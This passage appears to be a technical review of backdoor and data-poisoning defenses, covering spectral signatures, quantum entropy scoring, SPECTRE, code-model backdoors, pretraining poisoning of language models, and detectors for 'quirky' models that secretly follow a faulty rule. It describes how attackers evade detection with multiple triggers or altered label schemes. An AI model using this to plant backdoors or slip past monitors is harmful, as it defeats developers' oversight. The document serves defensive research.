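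Pooling also failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels. The signal was too weak even when they kept the mark in one place by turning off the random flips and shifts that training normally applies to images. A few altered pixels are a tiny change compared with the natural differences between photographs, so the network has to amplify the mark before pooling can reveal it.

The defense also worked on a more varied class, which might be expected to hide the poison better. This class merged cats and dogs under a single label, "pets", and the poison consisted of images of cars carrying the trigger. The defense removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

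### A few hundred documents among billions of words

An attacker who publishes web pages hoping that a language model will train on them controls much less than 5% of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how little poisoned data an attacker needs. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

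The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

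Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since planted a more complex backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They found that attack success rose with model size and stayed above zero when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training text.

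The lemma requires a greater distance as the pool grows if the number of poisoned examples stays constant. With *a* poisoned examples in a pool of *n*, ε is *a*/*n* and the required distance is σ√(6*n*/*a*), which doubles each time *n* quadruples. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If their share of all documents was similar, the lemma would require distances of about 410σ and 1,900σ, compared with 4σ to 6σ for the CIFAR-10 attacks.

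A spectral defense might still work, because the lemma's condition isn't necessary for success. For Gaussian data, the condition that the 250 anomalies failed to meet in the worked model requires a shift that grows only with the fourth root of the pool's size. Still, the attack keeps working as the training set grows, while the poison gets harder to find in one large pool. On CIFAR-10, sorting by label made the poison ten times more concentrated. Raw web text has no such labels, so the defender would need another way to gather suspicious documents into a smaller pool.

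### Spectral signatures in code models

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) reassessed the defense on models that write short summaries of code. The attacker adds useless statements or renames variables without changing what the code does, then pairs the altered code with a fixed, false summary. These changes are the trigger, which can be the same in every example, vary at random according to a grammar, or adapt to the surrounding code. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

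Earlier work on code scored examples along the top ten directions, whereas Tran and colleagues used only one. Le and colleagues compared this usual ten-direction setup with 27 others. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, the model that supplies the representations, and whether the defense discards 10% or 15% of the data. Testing all 28 setups with three triggers and three poisoning rates gave 252 combinations. The table shows attack success first after the usual defense, then after the best of the 28.

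| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Random, from a grammar | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adapted to the code | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setup was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that the best setup lowered attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. In one of the six, the attack failed under both setups, so the usual setup was worse at stopping the attack in only five. Le and colleagues picked the best setups by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so these figures show what the method could achieve with ideal settings.

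The defense worked better when less of the data was poisoned, even though the lemma implies that a larger poisoned share is easier to detect. This is probably because the poison left after removal can be enough for the attack to work. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the defense removes nine-tenths of the poison, slightly more than 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned, and an undefended attack at 1% succeeded every time.

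At a 1% poisoning rate, defenses that used one to three directions left attack success at 97.8% on average, while those that used ten or more reduced it to 10.8%. Because so few poisoned examples add little variance, their direction probably ranks below several that capture natural differences between pieces of code. Later defenses against several triggers whiten the pool to remove such natural differences first. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer directions are better at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, but the average differences there were only about 6 and 1.5 points, less than the margins of error.

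They also warn against judging a defense by its recall, the share of poisoned examples that it finds. Across all settings, recall correlated only 0.31 with actual protection, compared with 0.76 for the share of the retained data that is clean. Recall should do worse when poisoning rates differ, because the same recall leaves behind ten times as much poison at a 10% rate as at 1%. At any single rate, however, the two measures should rank defenses almost identically. The reported correlations at 5% are −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the clean share, so something besides the choice of measure must account for part of that gap.

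A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. Scoring along fifty directions instead of ten cut the grammar-based trigger's success rate from 100% to 50% and the adaptive trigger's from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger still worked every time, although its examples have the most in common.

### When poisoned and clean examples don't separate

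The spectral defense can work only if poisoned and clean examples lie in different parts of the representation space, an assumption called latent separability. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi and colleagues (2023) report that this separation is widespread among known attacks but avoidable. They designed attacks that bypass defenses relying on it, while keeping a high success rate and barely reducing the model's accuracy on clean inputs. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) describes recent strong attacks that easily break the separation.

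Separation can also fail when the attacker changes only how the false labels are assigned. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and tried to find the poisoned images with activation clustering, a defense that splits each label's last-layer representations into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned. It found 99.5% of the poisoned images when they all had the same false label, but 0.04% when each had the label of the class after its own in the list.

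More modes can't explain that failure, because under the second rule the poisoned images with any given label still come from one class and carry one mark. But the network can no longer learn to label every marked image "dog". It has to combine the mark with what the picture shows, and Hou and colleagues found that its predictions then depended on features spread across the whole image. So a shared cause doesn't guarantee a visible shift in the layer the defender examines.

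The shift may be visible elsewhere in the network. In the same attack, the two groups were separate in the middle layers but mixed again in deeper ones. Hou and colleagues built a detector that uses all layers together. It found nearly every poisoned image in most of their attacks, and 80.5% in the worst case on CIFAR-10. Even when an attack has a single target label, the groups may not separate in the last layer. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images in two of the eight attacks of that type.

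Khaddaj and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing any labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier toward "cat". A small tennis ball had a similar effect without any poisoning, because the classifier had already learned to respond to it from the ordinary training images. A detector that looks for a shared direction may therefore flag pictures with hats as readily as pictures with a red-square trigger.

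Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. An attacker can't easily get around this, since weakening the trigger also weakens the attack. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of compute. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to measure it for one red square on CIFAR-10, so their practical detector uses an approximation.

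## Several triggers at once: quantum entropy scoring and SPECTRE

The spectral signature defense scores every image by its position along a single direction, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still describes it that way. An attacker can exploit this by using several triggers. Suppose a third of the poisoned images carry a mark in one corner, a third a mark in the middle, and a third a faint stripe. Each mark may shift the representation in a different direction. If the three shifts are perpendicular, the pool's top eigenvector can line up with only one of them, and images with the other marks get ordinary scores.

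*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) studies this problem for data of any sort. A single outlier may look innocuous because its vector is no longer than a normal example's and no farther from its neighbors. A group of such outliers can still bias the pool's mean and covariance. If several processes produce the outliers, each may produce a different kind. For example, some outliers may be pushed in a shared direction, while others are merely too long.

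Two simple scores cover the extreme cases. If all the outliers share one direction, their position along the top eigenvector identifies them. If no group of outliers shares a direction, they can bias the mean only by being unusually far from it, so each example's norm (its distance from the pool's mean) identifies them. Dong and colleagues wanted a score for the cases between these extremes.

### Filtering along one direction at a time

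Quantum entropy scoring grew out of robust mean estimation, which means estimating the average of a distribution when an adversary has replaced a share ε of the samples. Removing distant points isn't enough, because in d dimensions whitened normal points already lie about √d from their mean. An adversary can put the bad points at that same distance, all on one side, and move the average by ε√d. With 1,000 dimensions and 5% bad points, this is 1.6 standard deviations. The best achievable error is proportional to √ε, which is 0.22 here and doesn't grow with the dimension.

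Such accuracy is possible because a small group of outliers can't move the mean without also raising an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, a fact introduced in University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025). To move the mean by s, a share ε of the points must lie s/ε away on average in that direction, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. For example, if 5% of the points move the mean by half a standard deviation, they add about 5 to a variance that should be about 1.

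The filter algorithm uses this fact repeatedly. In the version in University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025), it works as follows:

1. Give every point the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance. If the largest eigenvalue is below a fixed constant, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by τ, its squared position along the top eigenvector.
4. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − τ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score, and return to step 2.

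The point with the highest score loses all its weight in each round, so the process must end. The total weight that a group of points loses is proportional to the sum of its weighted scores. This sum can't be large for good points because their variance is bounded. When the top eigenvalue is large, bad points must therefore account for most of the total, so they lose more weight than good ones. For ε up to 10%, the lecture proves that the filter stops after at most 2εn + 1 rounds with an error proportional to √ε.

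The defense of Tran and colleagues amounts to one round of this filter, with a fixed number of images to discard. But the filter's task is easier than a backdoor defense's, because it can stop while outliers remain, as long as they no longer shift the mean much, and it may discard almost as many good points as bad ones.

Its weakness is speed, and University of Washington's *Lecture 14* (2025) gives an example that shows why. The adversary divides the outliers equally among all d axes and places those on axis i at a distance of 10i√(d/ε), half on each side of the mean. The pool's covariance is then

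(1 − ε)I + 100 · (1²e₁e₁ᵀ + 2²e₂e₂ᵀ + … + d²e_d e_dᵀ)

where e_i is the unit vector along axis i. Take 20,000 points in 100 dimensions with 5% outliers, which makes ten outliers per axis. The top eigenvector points along axis 100, where the variance is a million. One round of filtering removes the ten outliers on that axis and leaves the other 990 alone, because their position along it is zero. Axis 99 then comes to the top, with a variance of 980,100, and so on for a hundred rounds.

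All that work is unnecessary because the nearest outliers are 447 from the mean, while a normal point is typically 10 away, so their norms alone identify all 1,000 at once. Using the top-eigenvector score just once would rank 990 of the outliers below every normal point, for an AUROC of 0.01. But the norm isn't reliable in general either, since it misses the outliers in the same lecture's other example, which share one axis and have ordinary norms.

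### A score that weighs many directions

Dong and colleagues observed that after whitening, any eigenvalue well above 1 must come from outliers, whether or not it is the largest. A good score should therefore draw on as many of the large eigenvalues as possible. They look for a set of weights over directions, which they write as a matrix U. Its eigenvectors are the directions v₁, …, v_d, and its eigenvalues are the weights p₁, …, p_d, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. They choose U to maximize

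α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U)

where Σ is the pool's covariance. The first term is α times the weighted average of the variances along the chosen directions, so it favors directions in which the pool varies a lot. The second term is the entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is largest when all the weights are equal. The number α sets the balance between them. Physicists use the same entropy for quantum states, hence the name quantum entropy score, or QUE score.

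This problem has an exact solution. The entropy depends only on the weights, and for given weights the first term is largest when U has the same eigenvectors as Σ. If λᵢ is the variance along vᵢ, it remains to maximize

α Σᵢ pᵢλᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the weights adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one direction to another gains nothing, so the derivative αλᵢ − log pᵢ − 1 has to be the same for every i. This means that pᵢ is proportional to exp(αλᵢ). In matrix form,

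U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The QUE score of an example x in a pool with mean μ is

τ(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ)

or in other words the sum of its squared positions along all the eigenvectors, each multiplied by that direction's weight.

Varying α moves the score between the two simple scores. When α is 0, every weight is 1/d and the score is the squared norm divided by d. As α approaches infinity, the weight of the top eigenvector approaches 1 and all other weights approach 0, so the score approaches the squared position along the top eigenvector.

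A pool in three dimensions shows what happens in the middle. Suppose normal examples have mean 0 and variance 1 in each direction. Another 20% of the pool has the same spread but lies 3 standard deviations out along the first axis, half on each side, and 10% lies 3 out along the second axis in the same way. The pool's variances are then 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, and 1. Compare a typical outlier of each kind with an unlucky normal example at (1, 1, 3):

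| α | Weights | Outlier (3, 0, 0) | Outlier (0, 3, 0) | Normal (1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.11 | 5.72 | 2.33 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | 8.75 | 0.24 | 1.01 |
| ∞ | 1, 0, 0 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Scoring by the norm ranks the normal example above both outliers, and scoring by the top eigenvector still ranks it above the outlier on the second axis. Quantum entropy scoring with α between about 0.35 and 2.1 ranks both outliers above the normal example.

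The right α in this formula depends on how large the eigenvalues are, so it is awkward to choose. For outlier detection, Dong and colleagues first divide the covariance by its largest eigenvalue, so the top direction gets at most e^α times the weight of any other. They recommend α = 4, which makes that limit about 55. In the three-dimensional pool, the outliers then score 6.65 and 1.84, both above the normal example's 1.45. The method also works in the lecture's example with a hundred axes, where even the nearest outliers, on the axis with the least weight, score about 235, while normal points average about 1.

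Dong and colleagues prove that filtering with a modified QUE score, in which U also depends on the covariances from earlier rounds, can estimate means in about (log d)² rounds instead of d. The total running time grows almost in proportion to nd, the number of entries in the data.

### Outliers in k directions

To test how well the score finds outliers, Dong and colleagues built three kinds of data in which they could set k, the number of outlier directions.

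The first dataset was synthetic, with 128 dimensions and between 1,000 and 10,000 points. Normal points came from a standard Gaussian, and outliers came from tight clusters on k of the axes, at a distance of about √(k/ε) on either side of the mean. The second dataset used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector of 100 numbers. The normal words came from a Sherlock Holmes passage of about a thousand words, and the outliers came from the opening paragraphs of k Wikipedia articles. The third dataset had about 4,500 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 with a dead pixel. These 500 fell into k groups, and within each group the same pixel had the same fixed value.

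Both kinds of real data needed whitening. Dong and colleagues took the covariance from another passage of Sherlock Holmes and from about 5,000 fresh photographs, which served as the equivalent of a trusted set. They compared QUE with the norm, the top eigenvector, two methods based on distances to nearby points, and two standard software-library detectors (isolation forest and elliptic envelope).

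QUE beat both the norm and the top eigenvector on all three kinds of data, and for a wide range of α its average lead in AUROC over 20 trials was at least one standard deviation above zero. On the synthetic data, its lead over the top eigenvector grew with k. The best α fell as k rose, as the theory predicts, because the weights should be more spread out when there are more outlier directions. A large α also exaggerates small differences between directions with almost the same variance, and those differences may be due to chance. The comparisons with slower methods used only three or four trials each.

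The synthetic data heavily favored methods that use the whole pool. With 20% outliers in six directions, each outlier lies only about √30 ≈ 5.5 from the mean, while a normal point in 128 dimensions is typically 11.3 away, so scoring by norm ranks the outliers below nearly all the normal points. Methods that look for isolated points fail in the same way, because the outliers sit in tight clusters and are closer to their neighbors than normal points are. The outliers can be distinguished only by their directions. If the six groups are equal in size, the pool's variance is about 1.8 along their axes and 0.8 elsewhere, and QUE with α = 4 gives those six axes about nine times the weight of the others. An outlier then scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average normal point.

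Dong and colleagues also tried a dataset on which their method loses. InternetAds is a standard test set for outlier detection, and they used a version with 10% outliers:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.855 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Norm | 0.723 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| QUE | 0.626 |
| Top eigenvector | 0.539 |

The outliers in this dataset are easy to recognize one at a time because they lie unusually far from their neighbors, which gives methods based on single examples a clear advantage. But Dong and colleagues left the dataset unwhitened to match earlier work, so the table doesn't show how QUE would do with its usual whitening.

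Another weakness appears when there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compared many estimators of the mean and found that QUE was consistently the best when normal data were roughly Gaussian, but only after a repair. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, the original version had an error of 20.81, compared with 2.47 for a plain average and 1.04 for the repaired version.

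The fault was in the stopping rule rather than the score. The original rule removes points until the largest eigenvalue falls below a limit, about 1.7 when 10% of the data is bad. But chance alone pushes the top eigenvalue of clean data up to (1 + √(d/n))², as in the worked model, which is 4 when d equals n, so the algorithm kept discarding good points. Anderson and Phillips added the missing √(d/n) to the limit. Anyone who applies QUE to a language model's representations faces a similar ratio of d to n, with thousands of dimensions and perhaps a few thousand examples.

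### Whitening without a clean sample

A defender against a backdoor attack usually has no clean sample from which to compute the whitening. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) is designed to work without one.

SPECTRE also explains differently why the original defense fails. Clean representations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the poison commonly shifts representations in a direction where clean data vary little. Suppose clean images have variance 100 along some natural direction, such as dark to light backgrounds, and variance 1 along the direction of the shift. If 5% of the pool is poisoned and shifted by 6 units, the variance along the shift rises from 1 to about 2.7, so the top eigenvector still points along the background direction. After whitening with the clean covariance, clean data have variance 1 in both directions, and the pool varies most along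 the shift, where its variance is about 2.7.

The defender needs to whiten with the covariance of the clean images alone. Whitening with the pool's own covariance would give the pool a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, including the direction of the shift, so the shift would no longer stand out.

SPECTRE estimates the covariance of the clean data from the poisoned pool, using an algorithm from robust statistics that is similar to the filter for means but more elaborate. If clean data are Gaussian with a given covariance, one can predict the variance of any quadratic function of the data. The algorithm finds the function whose observed variance most exceeds the prediction, discards the points responsible, and re-estimates the covariance. It repeats these steps until no function's variance exceeds the prediction by much. The algorithm works on differences between pairs of examples so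 that the unknown mean cancels out.

The full defense takes these steps:

1. Train a network on the poisoned data and take a middle layer's representations of the images with the target label.
2. Reduce each representation from 4,096 numbers to its positions along the pool's top k directions, with k at most about 100.
3. Estimate the clean mean and covariance robustly, and whiten the data with them.
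4. Compute QUE scores with α = 4.
5. Discard the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The letter k now stands for the number of dimensions kept, not the number of outlier directions. In step 4, Hayase and colleagues subtract 1 from every variance before computing the weights, so a direction with the ordinary variance of 1 gets a weight proportional to e⁰ = 1, and the top direction gets a weight proportional to e⁴ ≈ 55.

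Step 2 is necessary because robustly estimating a d-dimensional covariance takes on the order of d²/ε² examples. Ignoring constants, 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison would require nearly seven billion examples, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per label. Even 20 dimensions would require about 160,000. The theorem that inspired the method therefore doesn't cover the experiments, and the evidence for SPECTRE is empirical.

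SPECTRE's performance depends heavily on k. If k is too small, the reduced data may not contain the shift. If k is too large, the data include directions in which clean images are far from Gaussian, which makes the covariance estimate inaccurate. One attack required k to be 55 or less, while another required 85 or more. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in its worst case. With k fixed at 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4% at worst.

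Hayase and colleagues therefore run the defense for each k, whiten the data again using only the images the defense kept, and choose the k that gives the highest average QUE score. The poisoned images should stand out most when the defense has removed them from the data used for whitening. This method removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% at worst, close to what the ideal k would achieve in each case. Run on all ten labels, the same procedure identified the label under attack in every case where the attack worked more than a third of the time.

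### Attacks with one, two and three triggers

For their K-trigger attack, Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned training images, which were trucks falsely labeled "deer", into K groups and changed a different pixel in each group. At test time the attacker changes all K pixels at once, which makes up for the network having seen fewer training examples of each trigger. With 500 poisoned images and three triggers, changing one pixel worked 74% of the time and changing all three worked 99% of the time.

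The table shows the share of triggered test images that the network classified as "deer", first without a defense and then after retraining with each defense.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral defense | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 0.2% |
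| 2 | 125 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

With 500 poisoned images, adding a second trigger is enough to defeat the spectral defense. It found 471 of the images with one trigger, but 172 with two and 147 with three. SPECTRE found 500, 495 and 486 with one, two and three triggers, respectively.

Using less poison also beat the older spectral defense, even with a single trigger. With one trigger and 250 poisoned images, the defense found 103, far fewer than in any of the runs with 250 that Tran and colleagues reported. With 125, it found none. It still discarded its quota of images, all of them clean, so the poison made up a larger share of what was left and the attack became more successful. Some of the differences in the table are probably noise, because each figure comes from a single training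 run. For instance, with three triggers and 250 poisoned images, the spectral defense removed no poison, yet the attack's success rate fell from 90.8% to 36.7%.

A different trigger could defeat the older spectral defense even with one direction and many poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues added a faint wave pattern to 500 training images. The spectral defense found 19 of them and left the attack working 97.6% of the time, whereas SPECTRE found 493 and cut this to 0.4%. Hayase and colleagues also tested attacks that keep the correct labels. These attacks distort pictures of deer to make them harder to recognize and add a small pattern in the corners, so that the network learns to rely on the pattern. In the nine of these attacks that used at least 62 but fewer than 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed every one. The spectral defense found at most one poisoned image in each attack that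 used 62.

### How much each step contributes

SPECTRE changes two things at once, the whitening and the score. To separate their effects, Hayase and colleagues ran it without whitening, and then with whitening based on the pool's ordinary covariance. These are the numbers of poisoned images it removed:

| Triggers | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
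| 1 | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 1 | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| 3 | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| 3 | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| 3 | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |

Without whitening, QUE did little better than the top eigenvector alone. In the largest three-trigger attack it found 153 images, compared with 147 for the spectral defense, and in the one-trigger attack with 250 poisoned images it found 131, compared with 103. Weighing many directions doesn't help much if nearly all the weight goes to natural differences between deer pictures. QUE did better with ordinary whitening, even though this makes the pool's variance equal in every direction. QUE then weights all directions equally, so its score is in effect the Mahalanobis distance from the pool's mean.

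So robust whitening accounts for most of the improvement. An overseer who has a trusted set that is large enough for the number of dimensions can skip the robust estimation and whiten with the trusted covariance, as Dong and colleagues did.

The choice of score still matters after whitening. This table gives the number of poisoned images that remained after the defense had whitened the data robustly and removed its quota, for different values of α:

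| Attack | α = 0 (norm) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (top eigenvector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trigger, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 2 triggers, 250 images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 3 triggers, 62 images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An α of 4 was best or tied for best against all three attacks, so it is a good starting value for a defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

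### Triggers are not directions

In the table, the top eigenvector did worst against one trigger and best against three, the opposite of what we would expect if each trigger produced exactly one direction. With one trigger, it left 118 of 500 poisoned images, while the plain norm left 3. With three triggers, it did as well as any other score, and the norm did worst.

Hayase and colleagues explain this by the strength of the attack. In the one-trigger attack with 500 images, the poisoned representations differed from clean ones in many directions. They also varied widely among themselves, unlike the compact, shifted cloud in the worked model. The pool's covariance includes that spread as well as the gap between the two means, so its top eigenvector need not point along the gap. Here it was 35.7 degrees off and didn't separate the two groups. The poisoned images' total distance from the mean,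 which combines their differences in all directions, identified them almost perfectly. In the weak attack with 62 images, the poison stood out along only one direction, and irrelevant variation in the others obscured it in the total distance.

Whitening may have made the top eigenvector less effective at finding poisoned images in the one-trigger attack. The spectral defense found 471 of the 500 poisoned images using the original representations, while the top eigenvector found 382 after robust whitening. Whitening magnifies variation in every direction where clean data vary little, including any variation among the poisoned images in those directions.

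A single altered pixel can produce such variety partly because random flips and shifts during training can put it in as many as 162 positions, about 16% of the image, and the network might represent these positions somewhat differently. The network also still processes the truck in each picture, which varies from one picture to the next.

Several triggers can still produce several modes. With two triggers and 500 images, the whitened representations of poisoned images split into distinct clusters. The three attacks in the table differ in both the number of triggers and the number of poisoned images, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to either one.

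Hayase and colleagues got better evidence on the number of triggers by testing nine other pairs of labels with one trigger and with three, using 125 and 500 poisoned images. In all 18 one-trigger runs, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison and left attack success below 8%. In six of the 18 three-trigger runs, attack success stayed above 10%. In one of those six, with airplanes labeled "truck", SPECTRE removed 374 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still worked 57.6% of the time. In another, with dogs labeled "cat", it removed 1 of 125, and attack success rose from 53.3% to 66.8%. So the near-perfect results for trucks and deer don't hold for every pair, and extra triggers make the defense less reliable.

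Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the failures, the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, no way of weighting directions would help. This explanation would fit the later finding by Hou and colleagues that the poison in some attacks separated only in the middle layers.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proved the first guarantee for this kind of defense. It assumes that the clean and poisoned representations each follow a single Gaussian, and that after whitening the poison varies less than clean data in every direction. If the gap between the means is large enough and there are on the order of d²/ε³ examples, filtering can reduce the poisoned share from ε to a constant times ε³. The proof shows that the top eigenvector lines up with the gap. In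 the one-trigger attack with 500 images, the top eigenvector was 35.7 degrees off, so that attack evidently doesn't fit these assumptions.

The same work shows that a defense which removes most of the poison each time can fail with repeated use. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. The defender filters their contributions in every round, but a few malicious ones get through each time. After long training on CIFAR-10 with 15% of participants malicious, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time against a version of SPECTRE. Wang and colleagues reduced this rate to 1.4% by training a second model only on filtered data, stopping its training early, and using it to check any input that the main model assigns to the target label.

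Hayase and colleagues tried at most three triggers in the pixel attack and two in the wave attack. These numbers were typical. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) found that earlier studies of multi-trigger attacks usually considered two or three triggers and rarely tested defenses systematically. More triggers should be harder for any method based on eigenvalues. QUE, for example, can put useful weight only on directions whose variance rises above the noise. In the worked pool of 5,000 examples, K equal modes in perpendicular directions would each have an excess variance of 1.8/K, which is below the threshold of 0.45 when K is five or more.

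## Language models with one faulty rule: EleutherAI's comparison

Most of the backdoor experiments compared one pooled defense with another. EleutherAI came closer to measuring what pooling adds, because it ran per-example and batch detectors on the same questions and often on the same representations. It used the kind of model described at the start, which answers some questions properly and silently applies a faulty rule to others.

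### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the first of these models. They assembled twelve sets of two-choice questions and gave each question both a correct answer and the answer that a fallible rule would produce. Six of the sets show how varied the rules are:

| Dataset | Question | What Bob checks instead |
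|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Is it the true sum with the first digit raised by one? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than zero? |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
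| Language inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a word such as "not" or "never"? |
| Science questions | Is this answer right? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? |

They then fine-tuned language models on one dataset at a time, training each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the rule if it contained "Bob". The rule often gives the right answer by accident. Berlin lies east of Greenwich, so the rule correctly places it in the Northern Hemisphere, but it wrongly places New York, which lies to the west, in the Southern Hemisphere.

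An overseer of a very capable model could check only its answers to easy questions, so the trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The detector then had to distinguish the hardest quarter of Bob's questions from the hardest quarter of Alice's. Difficulty increased with the size of the smaller number for sums and decreased with population for questions about cities.

This first detector scored one example at a time. At every layer, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the representation) estimated whether the statement was true. The detector combined these estimates into one vector and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy examples. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and it was close to 1 on most datasets where the model clearly treated the two names differently. Scoring a pool of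 outputs together could therefore have improved detection only slightly on this version of the task.

### A harder test with new names

A detector could have scored perfectly on that task by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names. The trusted set uses the first four Alice-like names and the test set uses the last twelve of each kind, so a detector that flags unfamiliar names will flag both kinds equally. On Mistral 7B, Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did better with the extra names only on modular addition, and often did much worse on the other datasets.

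They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose representations have 4,096 numbers at each layer. Their per-example detectors combined a set of features with a scoring rule. The main features were:

- **Activations**, which are the representations themselves.
- **Attributions**, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one of its attention heads (components that move information between words) gave its average output instead.
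- **Probe shifts**, which estimate how far similar interventions would disturb a probe trained to predict the model's answers on trusted data.

The scoring rule was usually the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how sparse the trusted examples are around a point with how sparse they are around its nearest neighbors.

The batch detectors also used the unlabeled test set. QUE whitened the test set with the trusted covariance, then gave more weight to the directions in which the whitened data varied most, using the score described in the last section. The likelihood-ratio detector fitted one Gaussian to the trusted set and another to the test set, then compared how probable each example was under the two. The mixture detector started from the same two Gaussians and used them to give each test example a degree of membership in each group. It then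 refitted both Gaussians and repeated the process until the fit converged.

### What the averages hide

These are the average AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report for the main detectors. They ran the last two batch methods only on Mistral.

| Detector | Uses the pool | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUE, activations | yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio, activations | yes | 0.828 | |
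| Two-Gaussian mixture, activations | yes | 0.778 | |
| Local outlier factor, probe shifts | no | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Local outlier factor, attributions | no | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | no | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis, activations | no | 0.816 | 0.741 |

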